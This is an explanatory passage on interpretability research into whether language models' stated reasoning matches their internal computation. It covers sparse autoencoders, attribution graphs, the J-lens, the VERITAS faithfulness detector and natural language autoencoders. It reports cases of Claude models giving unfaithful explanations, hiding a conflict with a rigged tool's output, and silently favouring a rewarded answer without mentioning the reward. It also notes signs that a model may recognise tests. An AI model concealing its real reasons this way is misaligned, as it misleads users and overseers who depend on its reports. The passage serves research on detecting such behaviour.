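One likely reason why single neurons respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent cinema, chess and rain. It can give each concept its own direction:

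- **Cinema:** (1, 0)
- **Chess:** (−0.5, 0.87)
- **Rain:** (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so a value of −0.5 could mean chess or rain. The two neurons together distinguish them.

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to recover such directions when they approximate a hidden state h as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction multiplied by an amount fᵢ of zero or more. With ĥ for the rebuilt state, the training loss is

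L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. For example, a text about chess in the rain gives the state (−1, 0). One unit each of chess and rain would produce this state, and so would two units of each plus one of cinema. The second term favours the first combination, whose amounts add up to 2 instead of 5.

Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts where a feature is most active and write a label. A common test is how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other text, so a label can score well even if it describes something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger.

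### Swapping features between prompts

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their "chain-of-thought" prompt placed three worked examples before the problem, while the plain prompt contained only the problem. They trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt, using hidden states from the last token at layer 2 of each model. They copied feature values from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

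In the larger model, copying the 20 most different features usually made the correct answer more likely. With the larger of two feature dictionaries, copying just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the effect varied widely and was often harmful.

Copying randomly chosen features often worked better than copying the ones that differed most, with a gain of 4.3 against 1.2 in what seems to be the clearest case. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But most features in a sparse code are inactive, so copying a random 20 out of roughly 10,000 should change very little. Part of the gain may come from passing the hidden state through the autoencoder, which alters it even if no features are swapped. A run with no swaps would measure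 this effect. Another useful test would be to copy features from a prompt with the same worked examples but a different problem, because the features may encode only that a number should come next.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 label 50 features for each prompt type, and scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the larger model, the average score was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without, a statistically significant difference. In the smaller model, the averages were almost equal, at 0.018 and 0.016. Even the highest of these averages is very low, since a score of zero means that a label has no predictive value.

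They conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. The experiment can't show this, because the models wrote no reasoning to check. The only written steps were the fixed examples in the prompt. More readable features wouldn't guarantee a faithful explanation either, because a model could have a perfectly readable feature for the professor's hint and still leave the professor out of its explanation.

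### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A researcher comparing an explanation with a computation also needs to know how the features affect one another. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on an 18-layer model, show these effects for a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

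The researchers first trained a "replacement model", which imitates Claude using 30 million features in place of neurons. It uses Claude's attention patterns, and "error nodes" account for the difference between the two models' activations. The graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed minor connections and grouped related features by hand.

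For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut operated at the same time. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

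The same method produced the trace of 36 + 59 that Barez and colleagues cite. The graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- **Approximate size:** features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

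Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers also traced the answer in the longer conversation where Claude claimed to have used the school method, and found the same features.

Claude's account is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But Claude described carrying a 1 and adding the tens, while the graph shows the model estimating the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums through a separate process.

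The last-digit feature was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which is further evidence that the feature affects its output.

In another case, Claude's stated reason matched the trace. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Preeclampsia was not mentioned in the prompt, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased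 appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem.

These cases can't show how often explanations are faithful. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Even in those, they traced only a small fraction of what the model was doing, so it could have a carrying step that isn't in the graph for 36 + 59. The replacement model could also reproduce Claude's activations through different steps, much as many circuits fitted the small XOR network. The interventions in Claude itself are therefore the stronger evidence.

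### Reading hidden states through the words they lead to

Tracing each prompt takes a lot of work. An easier approach is to find which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For a hidden state h at layer ℓ and token position t, the J-lens uses the average effect on the final layer L at that position and all later ones:

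J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_{L,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}, summed over t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual final rescaling, W converts the result into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose raising one coordinate of the hidden state by 0.1 raises the score for "Swedish" by 0.2 on average. A value of 3 in that coordinate then adds 6 to the score, before rescaling.

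The average is over ordinary text, so it may not reflect the state's effect on a particular prompt. If a coordinate makes "Swedish" more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it has an effect in every text.

### VERITAS

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the J-lens in a detector called VERITAS, which they released in October 2026. It sorts chains of thought into faithful and unfaithful in four steps:

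1. A language model reads a question and a chain of thought. The researchers record its hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses, and divide the chain into five phases of equal length.
2. They pair a chain labelled faithful with one labelled unfaithful for the same question. For each layer and phase, they average the differences between the paired hidden states.
3. They find the words whose J-lens directions best match each average difference. These "anchor words" include "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess".
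4. They measure how closely the hidden states for a new chain align with the anchor words, and a simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain.

The classifier receives three kinds of measurement. **Map** is the alignment strength at each layer and phase, averaged over the anchor words found there. **Profile** is the average alignment for each anchor word. **Dynamics** measures whether the alignments keep changing in the same direction from one layer or phase to the next.

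The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing gives 50%. The "probe" column shows the better result from two ordinary hidden-state probes, and the "judge" is a small language model that reads only the text.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B: VERITAS | Qwen3-4B: probe | Qwen judge | Llama-3.1-8B: VERITAS | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama judge |
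|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 85.2% | 81.9% | 58.1% | 88.4% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| AQuA | 76.5% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 53.6% |
| LogiQA | 71.9% | 56.1% | 60.6% | 68.8% | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.8% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 77.3% | 70.9% | 47.8% |
| HLE-Bio | 64.1% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 47.9% |

VERITAS does better than the probes and judges on every dataset. Its gain over the judges is 28.4% according to the abstract, but about 38%, or 20 percentage points, based on the averages in the paper's results. This comparison favors VERITAS because the judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, could not reason before answering, and were not trained on the labels. The advantage over other methods is sometimes small. On LogiQA with Qwen, a method based on the model's output scores reached 70.9%, one point less than VERITAS.

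Wang and colleagues also tested transfer between AQuA, LogiQA, TruthfulQA and HLE-Bio, the four parts of the FaithCoT-Bench benchmark. With Qwen, VERITAS kept 97–99% of its balanced accuracy when they reused the anchor words from one part and retrained the classifier on another. It kept 88–90% when they reused the classifier too.

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because even a coin toss has a balanced accuracy of 50%. VERITAS averages about 72% on these datasets, so a coin toss would keep 69% of its performance. Keeping 89% means a balanced accuracy of about 64%, which loses more than a third of the advantage over guessing. When Wang and colleagues applied a classifier trained on Llama to Qwen, it kept 81–89%, depending on how they grouped the layers, which is a balanced accuracy of roughly 56–60%.

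### Where the faithfulness labels come from

BonaFide is a hint test that keeps only chains whose final answer follows a misleading hint. A chain is labelled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it omits the hint or cites a made-up source. Because the label depends on the chain's text, VERITAS could succeed by detecting the acknowledgement. A model's hidden states will differ between reading "the metadata gives the answer as B" and reading an ordinary argument for B. Anchor words such as "text" and "provided" would fit this explanation.

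Expert annotators labelled the chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench over several rounds, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81–0.97). But agreement shows only that the annotators applied similar standards, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgments of faithfulness applies here. Outside researchers also can't inspect the activations of two of the four models that wrote the chains, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because both are closed.

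VERITAS also doesn't usually examine the model that wrote the reasoning. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B wrote some of the FaithCoT-Bench chains, but the main results combine these with the rest. For most chains, the hidden states therefore show how another model processes the text, and they can't reveal a cause that the original model left out.

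VERITAS may still be useful for finding chains that a careful reader would reject. To show that it detects more than such chains, Wang and colleagues would need to compare it with a text classifier trained on the same labels. They would also need to test it on a model's own hidden states as that model writes, with labels based on interventions in that model.

### Describing activations in sentences

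An anchor word can suggest what a hidden state is about, but it can't express a claim such as "the model has already worked out the answer". Natural language autoencoders describe activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

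FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both copies first train on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text up to that point, which gives a score of about 0.3–0.4. In the main stage, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use. This goal doesn't require readable English, so a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial writing style. The final scores were 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

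The verbalizer's descriptions could still contain a private code within ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In one test, the descriptions helped explain a misleading answer. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would assume the tool had returned 491. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

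The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, one described a text as naming a particular Korean historical chronicle, when it was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

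### Editing a description to change the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. In one experiment, they had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of this line, before the model wrote the next, mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state at the end of the first line. The new ending appeared about half the time.

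This vector may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment avoided naming the desired answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without that system prompt it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting vector at a single token in the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did.

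Comparing the two prompts had already shown that the reward influenced the answer. The edit adds evidence that changing the hidden state at one token can alter the choice. A random direction is a weak control, as in Eftekharizadeh's tests. A stricter control would be a vector of the same size from an unrelated edit to the same description.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) argues that a good reconstruction of an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is faithful. The paper separates the part of a description that identifies the activation from the part that says what the activation does. Suppose a description reads, "This is about Ingmar Bergman, whose nationality the model will use to answer." The mention of Bergman may be enough to reconstruct the activation.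 If the model actually goes directly from the film to the country, the rest of the description is false, but the reconstruction score may not drop.

The score's design supports their argument. The reconstructor has to match an activation at one layer, and the score doesn't depend on anything that happens in later layers. If two models had identical activations up to that layer but used them differently afterwards, the same description would get the same score for both, even if it was true of only one.

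Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score doesn't depend at all on what a description says about an activation's role. They acknowledge elsewhere that such words can affect the reconstruction, for example if a state that will lead to an apology tends to differ from one that won't. The words then raise the score by bringing the reconstructed vector closer to the original, and a false claim that did so equally well would raise it just as much. Their paper contains no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

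Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text. Deleting false claims related to the text also harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld read this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right activation more than truth.

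The developers had already conceded part of this in May. They advised readers to look for recurring themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods, as they did in their own case studies. They also said their analysis of false claims didn't cover claims about the model's thinking.

Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available when developers most need them, such as when a model may suspect it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern.

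The proposed standard is the Dallas experiment, because the explanation predicted "Sacramento" before the researchers changed the state, and the model could have answered otherwise. Natural language autoencoders could make such experiments easier to run. A researcher would edit a claim about an activation's role and check whether the reconstructed vector changes. If the vector doesn't change, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

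For *Persona*, the researcher could change "Bergman" to "Fellini" in the description and see whether the answer becomes "Italy". Asking where the film itself was made would help rule out a general association with Italy, because changing only the director should not change that answer.
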